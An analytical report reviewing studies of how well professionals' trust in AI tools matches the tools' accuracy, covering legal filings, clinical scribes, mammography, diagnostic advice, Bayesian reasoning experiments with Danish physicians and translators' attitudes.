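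Checking citations can't reveal what Williams calls errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or material fact. A New York judge has called such omissions a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may ignore binding decisions of the state's own appeals court. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A filing with these flaws can look like ordinary legal writing, and all its citations may be correct.

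A lawyer can check every citation and still file a brief that misses a decisive precedent, so an omission alone is not evidence that she trusted the tool too much. She may notice the omission if she knows the field well, or find the missing case by searching with another tool. Redoing all the research is more reliable, but then the tool saves her little time. A brief with such an omission may contain nothing fabricated, so it could pass New York's test for invented material and would not normally appear in Charlotin's database. Even if courts stopped finding invented cases, AI-assisted briefs could still be incomplete.

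## Do doctors' attitudes fit how well medical AI performs?

Most US doctors now use AI at work and think it helps them care for patients. The best support for that view comes from breast-cancer screening, where radiologists detected more cancers with AI in a trial of more than 100,000 women. The evidence is weaker for two other uses that clinicians like. AI-written notes often contain errors, and AI diagnostic advice has improved clinicians' records more clearly than patients' health.

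### What doctors and nurses report

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 81% reported some use or awareness of AI in their practice, made up of 72% who had at least one use for it and 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offers. The AMA's summary counts both groups as current users. The share with at least one use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. The AMA expanded its list of possible uses from 15 to 17 for the latest survey, but that is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

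| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

About 76% of doctors thought that AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, though 40% were equally excited and concerned about it. They worried most about patients' privacy and the relationship between doctor and patient, which accuracy tests can't settle. But 88% said that validating AI's safety and efficacy would be important in bringing it into their practice.

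*Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells the medical reference service UpToDate. In the survey, 74% of doctors and nurses called hallucinations a major concern, and 77% said they verify AI output. Nurses were somewhat less likely than doctors to worry that relying on AI will erode clinical skills (70% against 77%), and less likely to want sources displayed where they work (59% against 72%).

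In the same survey, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer is clinically valid without consulting another source, but the survey didn't test whether they could. The sponsor also benefits if clinicians worry about hallucinations, because UpToDate is one of the places where they check AI answers.

### Research summaries

Summarizing research is now the most common use of AI in the AMA survey. 39% of doctors report it, triple the share in 2024. That figure covers any product a doctor might use, so it can't be matched to a single error rate.

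Summaries are also hard to check. A doctor often asks for one because she hasn't read the studies, so she can miss an omitted trial as easily as a lawyer can miss an omitted precedent. The confidence of Wolters Kluwer's respondents is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for summaries than for any other use. A fair test would compare the AI with a human baseline, such as doctors answering the same questions with an ordinary search engine and a time limit.

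### Clinical notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note that goes into the patient's file. In a two-month trial at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used one for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 18% of these drafts omitted something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of the details the draft left out.

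Physicians made no edits to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data. These notes could all have been good, since about two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problems. Researchers would have to check the unedited notes to learn whether physicians trusted the drafts too much.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a higher error rate in a newer audit, *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each important one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes, for example, recorded what patients said by telephone as physical examination findings. Clinicians who reviewed samples of the surviving errors agreed with the models on 32 of 33.

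That rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues told the reviewing models to use a lenient standard for confirming suspected errors instead of a strict one, the share confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on the standard. The strict standard behind the 31.3% also excludes some real mistakes, since a physician who reviewed nine rejected candidates thought all nine were genuine errors. However, the scribes had no access to patients' records, which would have supplied the identities and dates they invented. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

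In Canada, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the tests that 20 AI scribes had passed to win the province's approval. In those tests, 60% of the approved products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine products invented information about the patient and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. These figures are for products that made a mistake at least once in two simulated visits, so they aren't error rates per note. The tests may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times.

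Canadian doctors responded that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews their notes, according to JMIR. That claim is partly about how often doctors catch the errors, which the audit didn't measure. Ontario had issued guidelines for reviewing the notes but didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had done so.

Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves. In a study for the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on five standardised cases, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The AI notes scored lower (HealthDay, 2026), and did so on every aspect of quality the raters considered (Fox and colleagues). The AI tools were less consistent than people when the recording included background noise, speakers in face masks or non-native speakers (TechTarget). But the human note takers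 worked from recordings. A doctor in a clinic also has to examine the patient and may write the note hours later, so her notes could be worse than the human notes in the study.

Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study of real encounters, in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. If that is roughly right, AI notes are worse than doctors' notes, but by much less than a reader would guess from the AI error rate alone. None of these studies followed patients to see whether the errors harmed them.

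### Image reading

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

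Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear, so AI helped find more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure. They did not show that it was better, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but overstates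 the statistical evidence.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the percentages also imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that standard screening would have found later, and finding them early may have helped. Some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't separate these groups or show whether fewer women died.

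Even so, this is strong evidence for a medical AI tool, because the trial had random assignment, a realistic comparator and an outcome that matters to patients. Radiologists have good grounds to trust the software as an aid in mammography screening. The trial doesn't support trusting it to read mammograms alone, since at least one radiologist read every examination.

### Diagnostic advice in Kenya and Nigeria

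Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's electronic notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care. However, 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

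In a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records as more appropriate, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore rules out a large short-term benefit, but a small one remains possible.

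Some benefits could also have come too late for the trial to count. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. The child may need surgery, but he might have seemed well for the next 14 days if she had sent him home.

The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the tool's most serious warnings. Experts judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be unsafe to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in the rest. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Clinicians at Penda praised the tool in a survey but often didn't do what it advised, even when the advice was sound. They may have trusted the tool too little, but they may also have lacked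 the time to act or known something about the patient that they hadn't written down.

A study in Nigeria shows how much the unwritten information can matter. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients, write a care plan for each, and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient. Later, for 491 of the patients, the physician compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

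The health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters, and 17 of the 19 who answered an exit question said they trusted its advice. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. In laboratory tests, the model's advice led to fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found. Health workers followed about a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that moved their plans closer to the physician's.

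Academic doctors who read the written plans for 59 of the patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the model's help reduced that share by 16 percentage points. But the physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of under four points, too small to distinguish from zero. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may know more about long-term risks, or that the physicians on site may have judged better what would work for a patient they had met.

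Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that judge AI only from medical records, including the first Penda study, because a language model can make a plan more complete on paper without making it much better for the patient. Fully trained doctors might use such advice differently from the clinicians in these studies, but these clinicians' satisfaction was clearly a poor guide to how much the tools helped their patients.

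### The urgent-care comparison

A widely reported US study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that AI gives better medical advice than doctors. It compared an AI system's recommendations with physicians' decisions in 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online urgent-care clinic, in summer 2024. The system, made by K Health, questions patients by chat, reads their records and recommends a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then sees the patient by video and can view the recommendations. Unlike ChatGPT, the system combines several machine-learning models with fixed rules.

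Expert physicians rated 77.1% of the AI recommendations as optimal and 2.8% as potentially harmful, compared with 67.1% and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions. The AI and the treating physicians got equal scores in two thirds of cases. The AI more often followed guidelines and ordered appropriate tests, while the treating physicians dealt better with patients whose story changed during the visit.

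K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and rate the cases. The raters could also tell which recommendations came from the software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a doctor's critique of the study, Shahriar points out that more than half of the cases where the software and the physician disagreed needed a third rater because the first two had given very different scores. No one followed the patients afterwards, and Zeltzer and colleagues don't know whether the physicians had looked at the recommendations before deciding.

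The study left out more than half of the clinic's 1,023 visits for acute symptoms in the period. The researchers dropped 290 because the software had not yet proved accurate for those symptoms, 94 because of incomplete records and 45 because a non-physician handled them. They excluded another 133 because the software's confidence was too low for it to make its usual recommendations. Shahriar objects that these low-confidence cases made up about one in five of the otherwise usable visits, even though the complaints were simple.

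If we count each low-confidence case, in which the software gave no advice, as a failure to give optimal advice, its score falls from 77% to about 60%, below the physicians' 67%. That would be too harsh as an overall verdict, because the physicians might also have scored worse on those cases, and a doctor can reasonably trust a tool more if it gives advice only when it is likely to be right. But the 77% then applies only to the visits in which the software gave advice. The study is decent evidence that AI can handle a sore throat or a urinary infection, but weak evidence that it is better than a doctor.

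### Can doctors tell which models are better?

Doctors' opinions of medical AI may or may not keep pace with its rising benchmark scores. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected analyses of nine clinical cases from physicians and several language models. Each analysis covered what to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Then 37 physicians scored and ranked the analyses, and the researchers used the results to calculate how capable each model seemed to those physicians.

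Physicians judged models with higher medical benchmark scores to be more capable, but the gain shrank as scores rose. In Lee and See's terms, their judgments had good resolution among weaker models and poorer resolution among stronger ones. The physicians may have missed real improvements. Or the last few points on a benchmark may come from rare facts that make little difference to an ordinary case. If so, the physicians were right not to be impressed. Xu and colleagues emphasise the limits of benchmarks, but they would need a third measure, such as how patients fared under each model's advice, to decide between these explanations.

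The shape of the curve may also be less meaningful than it looks, because nobody has shown that a rise from 60% to 70% on a benchmark is the same improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%, or that equal steps on the physicians' scale reflect equal differences in opinion. It is safer to conclude that physicians' opinions broadly follow benchmark performance. This is somewhat reassuring for doctors who choose between models by trying them, although nine cases are a small sample of medicine.

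### Are doctors keenest where the evidence is strongest?

The AMA found that, among doctors who considered a use relevant to their practice, 70% expected to be using AI for research summaries by the end of 2026 and 61% for visit notes, billing codes and charts, but only 45% for assistive diagnosis. Between 57% and 58% were enthusiastic about documentation uses, though only 28% had adopted them. The uses doctors favour are not the ones with the best trial results. Image reading has the strongest evidence of the four uses considered here, but it isn't listed separately among the ten that doctors most expect to adopt. However, few doctors read mammograms, so a survey of all specialties can't show whether radiologists undervalue the software.

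The tedium of writing notes explains the pattern better. Seven in ten doctors in the AMA survey saw opportunities for AI to take over tasks that contribute to burnout, and writing notes is an obvious candidate. A doctor can want an AI scribe for this reason without believing it is accurate. She can also check a draft note more easily than most AI output, because she was in the room. If she reads it soon after the visit, she should notice an invented examination and has a fair chance of noticing a missing symptom.

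Whether her enthusiasm is justified then depends on whether she reads the draft. The Davis physicians found serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. Suppose reading a draft takes two minutes and catches 80% of those errors. By the checking rule, reading every draft is worthwhile if a serious error that gets through does more harm, on average, than the loss of about 47 minutes of the doctor's time. A wrong drug or dose in a patient's file could easily do far more harm than that, much of it to the patient. Doctors who like scribes because they save time are reasonable, but those who skip the review because mistakes in notes seem minor are underestimating the risk.

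Doctors' slower adoption of AI for diagnosis fits the evidence fairly well. Studies have found better records and sometimes better-rated decisions with AI, but the Penda trial found no clear improvement in patients' health. Most of these tools still lack the validation that 88% of doctors want. A doctor who refuses all diagnostic advice from AI may still be too cautious. At Penda, nearly all the serious warnings that experts reviewed were sound, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them.

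## Do professionals give AI advice the right weight when its accuracy is known?

Clinicians at Penda Health fully followed only a fifth of an AI tool's serious warnings, but some may have had good reasons that they didn't record. Experiments can remove most of this doubt because researchers can state the tool's accuracy, control what doctors see, and calculate how much the tool's advice should change their minds. In one such experiment, Danish doctors gave an AI tool much less weight than a familiar test of equal accuracy. In others, doctors and teachers made the opposite mistake and accepted AI output that they had enough information to reject.

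### A dipstick and an AI tool with the same accuracy

A laboratory needs two to four days to confirm a urinary tract infection, so doctors usually rely on the patient's symptoms and a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. In late 2025, Huang and colleagues gave 372 primary care physicians, from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics, descriptions of six imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the chance again.

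The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive results from either a dipstick or a hypothetical AI tool. They asked the AI group to assume that the tool had clinical approval, and explained that it predicted the laboratory result from the patient's medical history and current dipstick result. Both groups read that their test would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

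By Bayes' rule, a positive result should double the odds of infection, because it is twice as common among infected patients (80%) as among uninfected ones (40%). A negative result is more informative and should cut the odds to a third, because it is a third as common among infected patients (20%) as among uninfected ones (60%). A physician who initially puts the probability of infection at 50% should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one.

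Physicians in the dipstick group changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Those in the AI group changed theirs by 7.6 points less, a reduction of 41%. The weights that Huang and colleagues estimated imply the following averages for physicians who start at 50%:

| Result | Bayes' rule | Dipstick group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

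The dipstick group's estimates came very close to Bayes' rule. The AI group shifted their estimates by about 15 points in either direction, as if a negative result were no more informative than a positive one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Doctors learn that a negative result on this dipstick is good at ruling out an infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool and did not work one out from the percentages alone.

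The AI group's averages also combine physicians who used the tool with physicians who barely did. About 34% of the group changed their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. A physician who moves from 50% to at most 53% after a positive result is treating the tool as if it flagged about 53% of infected patients and 47% of uninfected ones, which would make it nearly worthless. The physicians who did use the tool gave its positive results as much weight as a positive dipstick, but they still gave its negative results too little.

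Physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative result from the AI tool than after one from a dipstick.

### Did the physicians have good reasons?

Huang and colleagues asked the physicians what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Those who expressed scepticism ("I don't trust AI yet") or complained that they couldn't see how the tool worked were less likely to use it. Nobody mentioned liability, probably because Denmark compensates injured patients without assigning blame to individual doctors. The physicians' doubts therefore seem to have been mostly about performance. Those who ignored the tool tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations less, but they were no older, no less familiar with generative AI and, as far as national records could show, no worse at prescribing.

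A physician's uncertainty about a new product's accuracy figures doesn't by itself justify giving its results less weight. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to detect 70% or 90% of infections. An infected patient still has an 80% chance of a positive result, so the result deserves the same weight as if she were sure the figure was 80%. She should give it less weight only if she thinks the figures are too high on average. That suspicion would be reasonable for a vendor's brochure, but less so in an experiment that asked her to assume the tool had clinical approval. The physicians had also estimated the dipstick's accuracy before the researchers stated any figures, and their average estimates (76% and 50%) were slightly lower than the AI tool's 80% and 60%.

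Some caution is reasonable because the AI tool used the patient's history, part of which the physician had already read before making her first estimate. Counting that part again in full would be a mistake, so she should change her estimate a little less for the AI tool than for a dipstick. But the first estimate was high or low mainly because of the symptoms, which the tool did not use. The overlap is therefore too small to justify the response of the third of physicians who barely changed their estimates, and it doesn't explain why the others discounted only the negative results.

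### Counting the same evidence twice

The Danish physicians then assessed three more patients. For each one, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed with each other. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, and told others that it had not.

For physicians who had started with the AI tool, a positive AI result should double the odds, and the extra dipstick, which was less accurate, should multiply them by 1.4. If the two results are independent, the odds should rise 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times, which takes a physician's estimate from 20% to 41%. If the tool has already made full use of the dipstick, the odds should only double, and the estimate should rise only to 33%. Physicians in both groups raised their estimates equally, although a reminder appeared on every screen. Bayes' rule implied an average difference of 7.3 points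 between the groups, and the data rule out a difference above about three.

When physicians saw a positive dipstick alongside a positive AI result that already took the dipstick into account, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as when they saw the AI result alone. Physicians who gave the AI result too little weight on its own could therefore still prescribe too readily when shown the same evidence twice.

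Radiologists had made both errors in an earlier study. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read the same cases in all four ways, at least two weeks apart. The researchers treated the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

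The program was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy on average, but seeing the program's predictions did not, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. They became more accurate when the program gave a probability close to 0 or 100%, and less accurate when it gave one in between.

Giving the program too little weight can't explain why its advice made some readings worse. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that people who make only this mistake still benefit from the advice, though less than they could. In the model that best fitted their data, the radiologists also treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both came from the same X-ray, so they could count the same shadow twice. Giving the program less weight would reduce this second error but not remove it.

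These results don't conflict with the Swedish trial in which AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers. That trial tested different software, which also decided how many radiologists read each scan.

### Believing a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians were not told how accurate an AI was but could learn this from their patients' outcomes. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

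The classification was unrelated to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
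| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the "high sensitivity" label raised the rating by about 20 points. Following the label also made it harder to discover that it was wrong. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to an average of 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only three untreated for comparison.

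The AI's advice doesn't fully explain the physicians' ratings of the useless drug. They gave it 47 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had marked as unlikely to benefit. They had plenty of evidence that the drug made no difference to these patients, since the average physician treated about 11 of them, left 19 untreated, and would have seen about 70% of each group recover. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and these physicians seem to have done so whether or not the AI predicted a benefit.

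The experiments also do not show that the physicians trusted the classification because it came from AI, since no group saw the same labels from another source. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users who were not told that AI had made the classification. The researchers accept that a doctor who knows nothing about a disease may sensibly defer to a classification. That could justify the physicians' decisions about whom to treat, but not their ratings, which were supposed to reflect what they had seen.

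In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been. Those who thought it more reliable did not follow it detectably more than the others, so physicians' stated trust poorly predicted how much they relied on the AI.

### Errors planted in AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

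Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For those whose recommendations included planted errors, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the second group's results include some physicians whom the errors could not have misled.

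The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but their trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians who were shown planted errors had good advice for three cases, while the others had it for six. Scores would probably have fallen even if the researchers had left the three altered recommendations blank. Some physicians may well have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of ChatGPT, but the trial can't distinguish them from those who would have been wrong anyway.

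A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings of how suspicious each one was. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. Trained radiologists are unlikely to do so badly by themselves, so the wrong suggestions very probably misled them.

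Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists some reason for confidence, but not much. A tool that is wrong a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. However, the experiment does not show how much radiologists overtrust the software they use at work. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the altered recommendations in the Pakistani trial were wrong in half the cases. A doctor used to a tool that errs in one case out of 50 may reasonably check it lightly, then do badly in an experiment like these. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1 in which physicians did better when they saw an accuracy rating next to each recommendation.

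### A grade that was too harsh

Most of these experiments can't show whether people treat a mistake differently because it comes from AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with each of its five answers marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

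In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from AI. The unadjusted gap is 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. In the lenient version, the source made no detectable difference.

The suggested grade was three points too low, and teachers on average left almost half of that error uncorrected when a colleague had suggested the grade and slightly more than half when AI had. The result therefore shows a flaw in oversight of colleagues as much as in oversight of AI, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents it as a flaw in human oversight of AI. Teachers could have found the fair grade by counting the right answers, though some may have had their own views about how to award points. Monash also stresses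 that younger, better-educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the AI. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious, because the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance.

The teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work. Among those who explained their reservations in comments, three quarters raised ethical concerns, such as AI's inability to consider a student's illness or family circumstances.

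Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left more of a harsh AI grade in place because they take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. The paper also attributes much of the effect to a belief that the AI was more competent than the colleague, which is hard to reconcile with the teachers' lower ratings of the AI's ability.

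### How often attitudes and wrong advice affect decisions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Clinicians' attitudes before they used the AI affected how readily they accepted its advice in 10 of the 11 studies that examined this. Wrong advice made their decisions worse in 9 of the 10 studies that examined its effect.

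The first of these results uses a broad definition of attitude, which includes clinicians' confidence in their own ability and a preference for advice from a human. None of the 11 studies tested whether a better opinion of AI led to better decisions. A sceptical doctor will probably accept less AI advice, but the review can't show whether that helps or harms her patients.

Experienced clinicians usually trusted AI less than others did, and in two studies they were less likely to follow wrong advice. In their review, Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians as a group may therefore trust AI about the right amount, since experts have less to gain from it. But only six studies found that non-experts gained more from AI, while nine found similar gains for both groups and two found that experts gained more. There is better support for the review's other conclusion, that individual clinicians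 often couldn't tell which recommendations were right.

Few studies measure enough to connect trust with reliability. Only five of the 45 recorded clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. About 86% of the 140 reported positive results, but the review counted user acceptance as positive, so some of these studies may show only that clinicians liked a tool.

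### How the same doctors can make both mistakes

An August 2026 study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), caught the same group of doctors making both mistakes with the same tool. Its 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with a language model that cited sources. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also judged whether the cited sources supported each answer. Where the model disagreed with them, that judgement mattered a great deal:

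| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and gave up her answer when the model was wrong | 8% | 65% |

When physicians saw no supporting source, they rejected about two thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. When they saw one, they gave up about two thirds of their right answers in favour of wrong advice. A supporting source made them much more willing to follow the model, but no better at telling when to do so. The gap between how often they switched to correct advice and how often they switched to wrong advice was 26 points without a supporting source and only 12 with one. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them, so the source may not have caused the whole change.

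The same habit can lead a professional to reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose a doctor disagrees with a tool on 100 cases, the tool is right in 70 of them, and she can't tell which. If she follows it half the time, she will reject about 35 right answers and accept about 15 wrong ones. A researcher who counts only one kind of mistake could conclude that she trusts the tool too little or too much, depending on which kind it is. If she learns to follow the tool every time, she will make about 20 fewer mistakes overall and reject no right answers, but she will accept all 30 wrong ones. She can reduce both kinds of mistake together only by getting better at spotting the tool's errors.

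This doesn't explain why the Danish physicians favoured their own judgement while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments favoured the AI's. One likely reason is that the Danes had more other information. They knew the disease and had read the patient's symptoms, while the other physicians had only an invented disease and a label. The order may matter too, since the Danes committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's result, whereas the Greek teachers saw the suggested grade before they gave their own. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the program too little weight even when they saw its predictions together with the X-ray, so early commitment can't be the whole explanation.

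## Are translators right to doubt machine translation?

Translators who think machine translation is worse than professional work are now wrong about general text in many major languages. In a large 2025 test, judges rated the best AI systems at least as highly as human translators in most of the language pairs compared. Translators have much better reason to insist on reading the output before it goes to a client, and to doubt it in specialist fields and some smaller languages.

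### What translators say

The Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), a UK professional body, has twice polled its members and other linguists about generative AI. *Generative AI in Translation* (Hebblethwaite) reports that slightly under half of the 134 respondents to the first poll used it. *Generative AI, one year on* (Hebblethwaite, 2026) reports that a year later users outnumbered non-users, about a third of respondents had never used it, and 9% had tried it and stopped. The share who had never used it fell by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance in polls of this size.

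Most users ask AI about terminology or use it for background research, and very few have it produce translations. Hebblethwaite sums up their position as "terminology yes, drafting no". People who refuse to use AI often give several reasons. One respondent wrote that fixing the output takes more work than translating from scratch, but also gave two reasons unrelated to how well AI translates: that developers built it on copyrighted work and that it uses far too much water and electricity.

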